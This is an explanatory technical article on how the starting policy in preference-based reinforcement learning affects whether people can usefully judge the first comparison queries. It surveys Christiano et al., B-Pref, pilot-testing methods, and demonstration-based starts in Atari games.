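# Giving an agent a starting behaviour that people can judge in preference queries

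## How an agent learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, a game player or a chatbot, when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People look at two samples of what the agent does and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent then trains to score well on that network. The method is one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also counts learning from numerical ratings, corrections and advice in natural language as RLHF.

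At the start of training, an agent moves aimlessly or produces unusable text, and a person comparing two samples of this may have no reason to prefer either. To address this, researchers have tried copying human demonstrations, letting the agent explore by itself, reusing poor-quality data, and pretraining on large amounts of text. This section first explains the ordinary training procedure, which readers need to know to follow these approaches.

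In standard reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. The rule for choosing actions is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network. The training algorithm works by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely so that the total reward over time goes up. Someone has to supply the reward, but for a task like scrambling an egg it is unclear how to compute one from a robot's sensors. A rough substitute can lead the agent to behave in ways that earn a high reward but ruin the egg.

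Behavioural cloning trains a policy without rewards. A person performs the task while a computer records each observation and the action the person took. Supervised learning then trains the policy to output the same action when it receives a similar observation. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to language models, with example answers in place of recorded movements. Cloning needs someone who can do the task, which rules out, for instance, controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Comparisons only require a person to recognise better behaviour when they see it.

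### Once round the loop

Much later work builds on the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One of their tasks was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. They saw no clear way to write a reward function for this behaviour.

While the policy controls the robot, software records the observations and actions and cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings. In a preference query, the software shows a person two clips, and the person picks one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. The answers go into a database, which is used to train a second neural network, the reward model, to produce scores that agree with the answers as closely as possible. The reward model then gives the reinforcement learning algorithm a reward for every step the agent takes,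 including the great majority that no person sees. The algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of that reward, which slightly changes how the robot moves, and the next queries show the new movements. Acting, answering and fitting the reward model all happen at the same time.

The researchers taught the agent the backflip by answering 900 queries in less than an hour. For the standard robot and Atari tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then answered queries in three to five seconds on average. Across all these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

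Even if the agent starts well, the queries have to continue while it improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task, because the agent later reached situations unlike the ones in the early clips. In the game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

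That experiment used a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function in place of a person. Researchers like scripted teachers because they are free and consistent, and let an experiment run many times. But a scripted teacher can answer any query, even one comparing two clips of a robot twitching on the floor, by picking the clip that earned slightly more reward. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. The exception was the four-legged Ant, where human answers did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright robot. On the Atari game Q\*bert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game confuse people.

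### From answers to rewards

The reward model never receives a score from a person, only choices, so it needs a rule that connects the two. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score of the observation and action at step $t$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

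This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two segments' total scores. If the totals are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers the first segment. The chance rises to 73% if the first segment's total is 1 higher, and to 95% if it is 3 higher. Adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the prediction when both segments have the same length, so the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues rescale the scores to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them.

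Each answer becomes a label $\mu$, a pair of numbers that says how much weight each segment gets:

| The person's answer | Label $(\mu(1), \mu(2))$ | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Second is better | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Equally good | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes |
| Cannot compare | none | No |

Write $p$ for the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment, so that the second has probability $1 - p$. Training then looks for the reward model with the smallest cross-entropy loss, summed over the database $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs:

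$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal D} \big( \mu(1) \log p + \mu(2) \log (1 - p) \big)$$

Suppose the model predicted a 73% chance that the person would choose the first segment. If the person chose it, the query adds 0.31 to the loss; if they chose the other one, it adds 1.31. Under this loss, each query changes the gap between the totals by an amount proportional to $\mu(1) - p$, the difference between the label and the prediction. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and limits how far a single mistake can shift the scores.

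If an untrained robot lies in much the same heap in two clips, the person answers "equal" and the label is 0.5. A reward model that already scores the clips alike also predicts 0.5, so the correction term is close to zero and the model barely changes. The query is answerable, meaning that a person can form a judgement and would usually give the same one again. But it is barely informative, meaning that the answer hardly changes what the reward model predicts about behaviour that matters for the task. A pair that the person cannot compare is worse, because it takes up their time and yields no data. Christiano and colleagues point out that ties carry significant information as long as they are not too common, but with an untrained agent they may be too common.

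### Policy, reward model and visual encoder

A neural network starts with random weights unless someone supplies better ones. Supplying them is called initialisation. The loop contains more than one network, so it matters which one a researcher has initialised.

Initialising the policy changes what people see, because the starting policy produces the behaviour in the first queries. This policy might come from behavioural cloning or unsupervised pretraining. In unsupervised pretraining, an agent trains before receiving any human feedback, by seeking out varied states or, for a language model, by predicting text.

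Initialising the reward model changes what the policy trains towards after those first clips, but not the clips themselves. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. The policy still started from random weights. *Data Driven Reward Initialization For Preference Based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) addresses the related problem that initial reward models vary greatly with the random seed. It proposes initialising the reward model from data, which requires no additional human input.

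The visual encoder is the part of a network that turns pixels into a compact description. In the Atari reward model, the encoder was four convolutional layers that processed four stacked game frames, and a small layer after them produced the score. A researcher can pretrain such layers on images and build them into a policy, a reward model or both, so that the network has less to learn from each example. But a policy with an excellent encoder and random output weights still acts at random, so its clips are no easier to judge.

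### From 2011 to 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two groups who independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues objected that numerical rewards are often arbitrary, citing a medical problem in which a patient's death counts as −60. They instead asked which of two actions was better in a given situation. A program answered by simulating each action, following the current policy afterwards and comparing the results. Their algorithm began with a random policy, which no person had to watch.

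The other group compared whole behaviours and intended a human to judge them. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) were interested in swarms of small robots, where an expert can hardly demonstrate what a single robot should do. Instead, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program then fits a scoring function to the rankings, and a search finds a new policy that scores well and differs from those already shown.

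Akrour and colleagues had already noticed that the first query is a problem because policies with random weights are usually "quite uninteresting and therefore hard to rank". For the opening pair, they chose the policy that spread its time most evenly over many distinct combinations of sensor and motor readings, and then the policy that overlapped least with it. In a maze task and a task with two exploring robots, this pair brought no real advantage over a random start after the first few steps. But the "expert" in both tasks was a program that measured quantities such as the distance to the goal. Such a program can rank dull behaviour without difficulty, so the experiments could not show whether choosing the pair this way helps a person.

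A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) introduced a better way to choose each new demonstration, based on how much it was expected to help find a good policy. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough for two small benchmark problems, driving a car out of a valley and treating cancer.

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as the same basic approach on a much larger scale. They used deep networks instead of linear scores over hand-made features, and had people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as this earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

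### The untrained policy in the first queries

According to the 2017 paper's appendix, the first clips in every run came from an untrained policy with random weights. Comparisons of these clips made up 25% of the total in the robot tasks (175 of the 700 in a run with human answers) and about 9% in the Atari games (500 of 5,500). The rate of queries then fell during training, and in the robot tasks it had halved after two million frames.

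In the worked example for *rl-teacher*, the public implementation of the method, the robot takes random actions while the program gathers 875 segments. The program then pauses until a person has compared 175 pairs, the same number OpenAI used in its example command when it announced the code. The reward model trains on the answers and the policy begins to improve only after these comparisons are finished.

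An independent reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, indicates how long this opening phase takes. The task was to keep level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro. Collecting 500 answers about a random policy took about an hour, pretraining the reward model took half an hour, and training the policy took another hour. Each early answer therefore took about seven seconds, compared with the three to five that Christiano and colleagues report for the average query. This was a single run with a different interface, so random behaviour may not explain the difference.

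So a random start can work, perhaps partly because the instructions gave the contractors ways to rank one failure above another. For Ant, they were to prefer an upright robot or, failing that, the robot with the higher centre. For Hopper, they were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. Such rules could not settle every comparison. In the pendulum task, contractors were told to expect "a lot of ties" when the pendulum was already down and many "can't tell" answers when it was off the side of the screen. Christiano and colleagues do not report how many of the first comparisons ended in ties or "can't tell" answers, so their agents' eventual success does not show how much of that first quarter was useful.

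In harder tasks, random behaviour is less likely to give good coverage, which is the share of the relevant situations and behaviours that the agent's samples include. A kitchen robot that waves its arm at random may never touch the egg, and then no query can show it handling one. A better method of choosing queries does not help, because it can choose only among clips that the policy has produced. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, argued that a person can tell the agent very little by comparing such uniform clips, while Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, expected the clips to be hard to judge. Either way, the difficulty is circular, because the agent needs useful answers before it can behave well, but people can't give them until it does something worth judging.

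## Testing whether people can answer the first queries

Before paying for thousands of answers, a researcher can test how well a few people judge clips from a proposed starting policy. A query can fail to give the reward model useful information in three ways. Each has different signs and needs a different fix.

The person may be unable to judge a pair of clips. Two clips of a robot arm might differ by only a few degrees at the elbow, or a robot's body might hide the foot they need to see. One clip may well be better, but the person can't tell which, and they guess if the software requires a choice.

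The pair may be a true tie, such as two clips of an untrained robot lying in a heap. The person can see both clips clearly, and "equal" is the right answer.

People may also give clear answers about states that don't matter for the task. Someone can easily prefer the smoother of two arms waving in an empty corner, but the reward model learns only about waving and nothing about opening the door. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, found a related problem in tasks with several stages. They asked people to compare 20-step clips of a simulated arm opening a window, all from an expert policy, and people clearly preferred clips from later in the task. Such an answer teaches the reward model that pulling the handle comes after reaching for it, but doesn't teach the agent how to reach. If people judge clips from different stages by the stage alone, the number of wasted queries can grow with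 the square of the number of stages.

When people can't judge a pair, a longer clip, a better camera angle or clearer instructions may help. These changes don't help with a true tie or an irrelevant answer. In those cases the agent has to do something different, which for the first queries means starting with a different policy.

### What a scripted teacher leaves out

A scripted teacher can judge any pair of clips, because even the smallest difference in reward determines its answer. The ideal teacher in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, can't report a tie and picks the second clip when the total rewards are equal. Scripted experiments can still contain true ties, for example in Atari games where most short clips earn no points. They can also contain any number of irrelevant answers.

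When an agent with a better starting policy learns faster from a scripted teacher, its clips may have covered more of the task, but ease of judging can't explain the difference. The experiment measures coverage, not how hard people would find the clips to judge. With real people, the advantage could be larger if purposeful movement is easier to compare than twitching, or smaller if the new behaviour is varied but confusing.

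### How little a close call teaches

We can use the Bradley-Terry model to quantify what the scripted teacher leaves out. Suppose the reward model gives each of two clips an equal chance of being preferred, and the person's own scores for them differ by 0.2. The person then picks the better clip 55% of the time, barely above chance.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose queries by their information gain. Write $q$ for the answer, $Q$ for the query, $\omega$ for the person's true preferences and $H$ for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

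$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\, H(q \mid \omega, Q)$$

The first term is the reward model's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the person's preferences, because people waver over close pairs. In the example both answers are equally likely beforehand, so the first term is 1 bit. If the person picks the better clip with probability $p$, the answer supplies

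$$I = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which clip is better.

| Gap between the clips' scores | Chance of picking the better clip | Information in one answer | Chance that two independent answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.007 bits | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits | 91% |

An answer about the pair with a gap of 2 carries about 66 times as much information as one about the pair with a gap of 0.2. For close pairs, halving the gap cuts the information per answer to about a quarter. After one answer about the wide pair, the reward model gives the chosen clip an 88% probability of being better. Reaching the same probability for the close pair requires one clip to lead by ten votes, which takes about 76 independent answers on average.

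A scripted teacher that always answers consistently provides the full 1 bit for either pair, which for the close pair is about 140 times what a person would provide. An experiment with such a teacher can therefore make a batch of nearly identical clips look like a good use of queries, even though the batch would be nearly useless with human teachers.

The calculation covers only which clip is better. A clear preference between two waving arms also scores 0.47 bits, whether or not waving matters.

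### Simulated teachers that skip, tie and err

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because a teacher that never errs or hesitates is unrealistic. It contains six simulated teachers for two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Five of them depart from the ideal in one way each:

| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Pick the clip with the larger total reward |
| Stochastic | Pick at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
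| Mistake | Pick like the oracle, but give the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discard the query if both totals fall below a threshold |
| Equal | Answer "equal" if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Give each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, then pick the larger total |

The myopic teacher simulates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

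The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with teachers that skipped queries or declared ties, but often did badly with teachers that gave wrong answers. On the four-legged walking task, skips and ties even led to better results than the oracle's perfect labels. If the same holds for people, an interface should let them skip a query, because guessing would do more harm than leaving it unanswered.

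These teachers are less use for studying the first queries, because of how the benchmark sets its thresholds. Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $H$ is the length of a clip, $T$ the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the average total reward that the current policy earns per episode. The threshold is a tenth of what the agent earns in an average clip. With 50-step clips from 1,000-step episodes, a trained walker that earns 900 per episode earns 45 in an average clip, so the Equal teacher declares a tie when the rewards of two clips differ by less than 4.5. An untrained walker that earns 20 per episode earns 1 in an average clip, so the teacher picks a winner whenever the difference is at least 0.1. The teacher therefore separates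 clips by the smallest differences early in training, when a person would probably struggle most to judge them.

The Skip rule discards pairs in which both clips are poor, but never two excellent clips that a person couldn't tell apart. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated teacher that skips when the totals are too close, with a much wider threshold of 50% or 70% of an average clip's reward. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, the chance that a person answers "About Equal" falls gradually as the gap between the clips grows. With the model's usual setting, it is 46% for two equally good clips and 22% when the gap is 2. Experiments are needed to show which of these rules resembles a person.

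### What real people do with close pairs

Mu and colleagues showed people pairs of clips with small, medium and large differences in true reward. As the difference grew, people answered more of the queries and more of their answers agreed with the reward function. *S-EPOA* (2024) had already reported that answers agreed less often when the difference was small.

Mu and colleagues also collected 100 judgements in each of three training runs on a simulated two-legged walker. When the software chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, people gave a preference on 53% of them, and 67% of those preferences were correct. When it chose pairs that a trained network expected to be easy to tell apart, people gave a preference on 63%, and 87% of those were correct. Per 100 queries, choosing by disagreement yielded about 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, while choosing easy pairs yielded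 about 55 right and 8 wrong. The walkers' average return was 266 with the first method and 421 with the second.

On the same task with the harder selection, only 16% of pairs were clear enough for the team's simulated teacher to answer, while real people answered 53%. The batches weren't identical, but the difference is large. People seem to attempt many pairs that a cautious program would skip, and get a good share of them wrong.

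Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, controlled the difficulty more tightly. They trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot to walk at five body heights and five angles of tilt. Five people saw a reference video of the target posture above two candidate videos, and chose "Left is better", "Right is better" or "Can't decide". Each person answered the same 105 queries, taking about seven seconds per answer. When the two candidates were almost equally far from the target, people chose "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. They never chose it when the differences were widest. When they picked a side, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the closest pairs.

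That is much better than the 67% on the walker, and the reference video may explain part of the difference. The participants knew exactly what to look for and had only height and tilt to consider, whereas a person watching an untrained robot flail has to work out what counts as slightly less bad.

In these studies, an answer is "right" if it agrees with a reward function, which isn't always the same as good judgement. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

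None of this is direct evidence about the first queries. The four-legged robot's policies had finished training, and Mu and colleagues drew their clips from a fixed dataset. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot-arm clips per task, but the interface offered no tie option, so we can't tell guesses from judgements in the data.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, tested people while agents were learning. They added a skip button after finding that pairs chosen for disagreement between reward models often looked identical to people. On two robot-arm tasks, users found the queries easier with an agent whose reward model had trained on earlier tasks than with PEBBLE, which begins with unsupervised exploration. Hejna and Sadigh think the earlier training steered the arm towards objects, making its behaviour easier to tell apart.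 A better start can therefore probably make queries easier for real people. But a pretrained reward model affects the clips only after the policy has trained on it for a while, and the researchers compared the two methods, not the opening queries with later ones. Each project still has to find out for itself how many of an untrained agent's first pairs people can answer.

### Running a pilot

This test is quick. Suppose a researcher draws 50 random pairs from the starting policy's clips and shows 20 of them again later, with left and right swapped. At seven seconds per answer, the 70 queries take one person about eight minutes, or five people about 40 minutes in total. With 50 pairs, if the measured skip rate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. That is precise enough to reject a hopeless starting policy, but not to choose between two similar ones.

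Participants need some preparation, or the pilot will mostly measure their confusion about the task. For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), an expert worked through five example comparisons per task, and people judging Atari clips first played the game for at least ten minutes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing people the agent's actual behaviour before asking for preferences, so they have a realistic idea of what it can do.

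The interface should offer four answers: left, right, equal and can't tell. "Equal" suggests a true tie, while "can't tell" suggests that the person couldn't judge the pair. Many interfaces merge the two, as DAPPER did with its "Can't decide" button. Bıyık and colleagues asked a follow-up question that also helps here: "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?" They also asked participants to rate how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale.

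The researcher then records the share of "can't tell" answers, the share of "equal" answers, how often people repeat their own answer, how often they agree with each other, and how many seconds they take.

| Pattern | What it probably indicates | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many "can't tell" answers, and slow ones | People can't judge the pairs | Longer clips, another camera angle, a clearer task description |
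| Many "equal" answers, given quickly, on which people agree | The pairs are true ties | A starting policy with more varied behaviour |
| Few skips, but people contradict their own earlier answers | People are guessing | Treat the pairs as ones that people can't judge |
| People repeat their own answers but disagree with each other | They judge by different standards | Rules for which failure is less bad, with examples |
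| Very fast answers with little agreement | People aren't paying attention | Shorter sessions, or other participants |
| Steady, shared answers, but the clips omit key parts of the task | The answers concern irrelevant states | A starting policy that reaches those parts |

Two people who choose left or right at random still agree half the time, so 50% agreement means the answers carry no information. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, 79% agreement corresponds to a gap of about 2 between the two options' scores. People tend to agree more with their own earlier answers than with other people's, because they remember what they chose, so repeated queries should come late and with the sides swapped. Swapping the sides also reveals anyone who always clicks on the left.

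Measuring repeat agreement is worth the extra queries because it can reveal difficulty that people don't report. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) put the same scenarios to people more than once. Their answers were less stable on the more difficult scenarios, and they agreed with each other much less where answers were unstable.

A moderate number of ties isn't necessarily a bad sign. In B-Pref, the selection methods that got more ties from the Equal teacher also produced better agents, presumably because the remaining answers were very informative.

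Time per answer is useful for comparing two starting policies only when the same people do the same task, because it varies widely between tasks. Contractors took only a few seconds per pair to compare the short clips of Christiano and colleagues. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people comparing settings for an assistive robot made about 41 comparisons in half an hour, or one every 44 seconds, and became severely tired. For long research reports written by a language model, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) suggests 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flags any answer that took less than three minutes.

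Training people who disagree with each other may bring their answers closer together, but more agreement in a pilot doesn't show that the answers are more useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people taught to judge clips by a particular rule followed it more closely in their answers. The learned rewards improved when the rule was to consider how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible, but performed comparatively poorly when it was to add up the reward within the clip, which is the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry formula used here.

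The last row of the table needs a separate check, because all five measurements can look excellent even if the agent never does anything relevant to the task. Before the pilot, the researcher can list the events the task depends on, such as touching, gripping and pulling the handle, and then count how many clips contain each one.

### Learning to land from random play

*An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) showed how much a missing event can matter in Lunar Lander, a simple video game. The player rotates a falling spacecraft left or right and fires a thruster at its base, trying to land gently between two flags. People find the spacecraft very hard to control, so they can't easily demonstrate a good landing.

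The researchers developed a new method for the game and compared it with ordinary preference learning on randomly chosen clips. With 15 minutes of human time per run, ordinary preference learning produced a successful policy in only one of three runs. In the other two, the agent learned to hover. According to Rahtz and colleagues, these policies never produced examples that would have let the user give informative preferences. The user could presumably tell a steady hover from a wobbly one, but without clips of landings, the user's preferences couldn't teach the reward model what a good landing looks like.

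Their own method builds a set of simple behaviours from random play. The user watches videos of a randomly controlled spacecraft and marks individual frames as good or bad examples of a useful state. About 400 marked frames are enough to train a classifier that recognises the state. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to reach the state and stay there, using the classifier's output as the reward.

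The first such state was a level spacecraft that was hardly moving, and it produced a policy for steadying the descent. This policy sometimes drifted sideways, and the user marked examples of the drift and turned them into two more policies, one for flying steadily left and one for flying steadily right. The fourth behaviour, dropping the last short distance to the ground, came from frames of random play in which the engine was off. Defining all four took about an hour.

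The user could now demonstrate landings without touching the original controls. At each step, the interface simulated what each of the four policies would do over the next few moments and showed the results as short videos. The user picked the best one, the spacecraft moved to where that video ended, and the interface offered four new continuations. The user landed successfully in 80% of these demonstrations.

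Each choice also answered three preference queries, because the user had preferred the chosen video to each of the other three. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons in the usual way. In all three runs, eight demonstrated episodes followed by 90 minutes of reinforcement learning produced a policy that landed in over 90% of episodes. The demonstrations took about 15 minutes of the user's time.

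The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Ordinary preference learning received 15 minutes of human time, while the full procedure took about an hour and a quarter. With more queries, ordinary preference learning might eventually have included a clip of an accidental landing. Three runs of one small game are also weak evidence, and previewing four futures from the same moment requires a simulator. But a real person gave the answers, and the failed runs show what happens when the agent's clips leave out the part of the task that matters.

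Rahtz and colleagues also tried adding behavioural cloning to the preference learning, so that the policy copied the demonstrated actions while it trained on the learned reward. To their surprise, this did worse than preference learning alone. They suggested using cloning beforehand instead, to give the policy its starting behaviour.

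## Starting from demonstrations

A year before Rahtz and colleagues made that suggestion, Ibarz and colleagues had used cloning in nine Atari games. They cloned an expert's play to get a starting policy, then kept part of the cloning objective while the agent learned from preference queries. A scripted teacher answered most of the queries, but contractors answered them in some runs.

### Copying an expert's actions

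For the cloning, they used DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) for games in which the agent receives its score. For each of the 18 joystick actions, DQfD's network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

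Q-learning trains the estimated value of each action to equal the reward that follows it plus the slightly discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Recorded play is a poor basis for this because the expert takes only one action in each situation, so no data corrects the estimates for the other 17. If one of those estimates is too high, Q-learning treats that action as the best one and passes the error back to earlier situations.

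DQfD therefore adds a loss that pushes the expert's action above the others by a margin:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\,\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the expert took. The margin $l$ is 0 for that action and, in the version Ibarz and colleagues used, 1 for every other action. Suppose the expert fired, and the network assigns 2.0 to firing, 1.8 to moving left and lower values to everything else. Firing already has the highest value, but moving left plus the margin comes to 2.8, which is 0.8 more than firing, so the loss is 0.8. The loss is zero only when the value of firing is at least 1 higher than that of every other action. An agent that picks the highest-valued action then does what the expert did.

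The margin loss isn't enough by itself because it doesn't relate the values of consecutive situations, and reinforcement learning can't improve on the copied behaviour unless those values are consistent. DQfD therefore trains with the margin loss and the Q-learning losses together. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout training, and the algorithm applies the margin loss whenever it draws on them, but never to the agent's own play.

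### Cloning, labelling and cloning again

Ibarz and colleagues removed the score from the screen and combined DQfD with the reward model of Christiano and colleagues. Training went as follows:

1. An expert game tester played each game between three and nine times, which gave 10,475 to 75,472 recorded steps per game.
2. The policy trained on the recordings alone for 20,000 batches.
3. The cloned policy played the game, and software drew 500 random pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
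4. The teacher labelled the 500 pairs.
5. The reward model trained on these labels for 50,000 batches.
6. The policy trained on the recordings again for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model.
7. The policy played for 100,000 steps and learned from the predicted rewards, the teacher labelled new pairs, and the reward model trained on all the labels so far. This step ran 500 times.

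The policy trains on the recordings twice because the teacher needs behaviour to compare before the reward model has learned anything. In the first round, nobody has answered a query, so the reward model outputs small random numbers and the Q-learning losses provide only noise. The useful training signal comes from the margin loss, though the noise helps to prevent overfitting. After the first answers, the reward model can score every step of the recordings. The second round uses those scores to give the demonstrated actions consistent values, which are a sensible starting point for reinforcement learning.

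In some runs, the first batch also produced 1,000 labels without any work from the teacher. For each pair of agent clips, software added two comparisons by matching each clip with a random clip of the expert's play and recording the expert's clip as the better one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues point out in their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) that this assumes human play is always preferable to the agent's.

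Each run lasted 50 million agent steps. On the full schedule, the teacher gave 6,800 labels: an initial 500, then 6,300 more at a falling rate. That rate had halved after 5 million steps and was about a tenth of its starting level by the end. Reduced schedules used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. The researchers ran each set-up three times with the scripted teacher.

### Results in nine games

The table shows average scores. The cloning scores come from Hester and colleagues, who trained a policy on the same recordings by ordinary supervised learning. The last two columns show results from Ibarz and colleagues on the full schedule with the scripted teacher.

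| Game | Expert | Cloning alone | Preferences alone | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 |
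| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely scores by exploring on its own. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, demonstrations made no significant difference. They worsened performance in Enduro, and possibly in Seaquest.

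A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement, and half of them gave scores similar to the full set. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Adding preferences to cloning also helped a good deal. Agents trained with both beat agents trained only by cloning in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so even on the shortest schedule. In Private Eye, preferences seriously damaged the cloned behaviour unless training included the automatic labels.

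The cloned policies played poorly. Small mistakes take a cloned agent into situations that the recordings don't contain, where it makes more mistakes. But a starting policy doesn't have to play well, as long as it produces clips worth comparing. Hester and colleagues also trained an agent on the true score without demonstrations. It averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 576 for the clone, and 154 in Private Eye, compared with 43,048. Even a weak clone reaches parts of these games that an agent exploring by itself almost never finds, so queries can include clips from those parts.

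We can't credit the whole improvement to better first queries, though. Besides supplying the starting policy, the demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory, the margin loss kept pulling the policy towards them, and they were used to produce the automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues report no run in which the demonstrations supplied only the starting policy. When they phased out the margin loss during training, scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell, so a good starting policy was not enough in those games.

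### Ties in games with rare rewards

Starting with a policy cloned from demonstrations didn't prevent ties. Rewards are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye that in a high proportion of pairs neither clip contained any, so the scripted teacher labelled the two clips equal. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that rare rewards make preference learning harder because fewer labels are informative.

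The automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and made no significant difference in most of the other games. They may have helped in these three because they always mark one clip as better. The researchers also had the teacher compare pairs of clips of the expert, so that the reward model would learn about more of the game, but this didn't change performance.

Enduro had the opposite problem. The car earns points continuously at a rate that depends on its speed, so the scripted teacher chose between nearly identical clips. The reward model couldn't reproduce many of these choices, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. The model still learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent played well.

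### When people gave the answers

In a separate set of runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled the clips, on either the full schedule or half of it. These runs used demonstrations but no automatic labels. The contractors labelled a new batch about every six hours, or around every 12 rounds of training, whereas the scripted teacher answered after every round.

In most games, the agents scored about as well with human answers as with scripted ones. With human answers, they did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. To test the effect of such mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the scripted teacher's answers. Error rates in this range had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. That game had few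 informative labels, so a handful of wrong ones could presumably do more harm.

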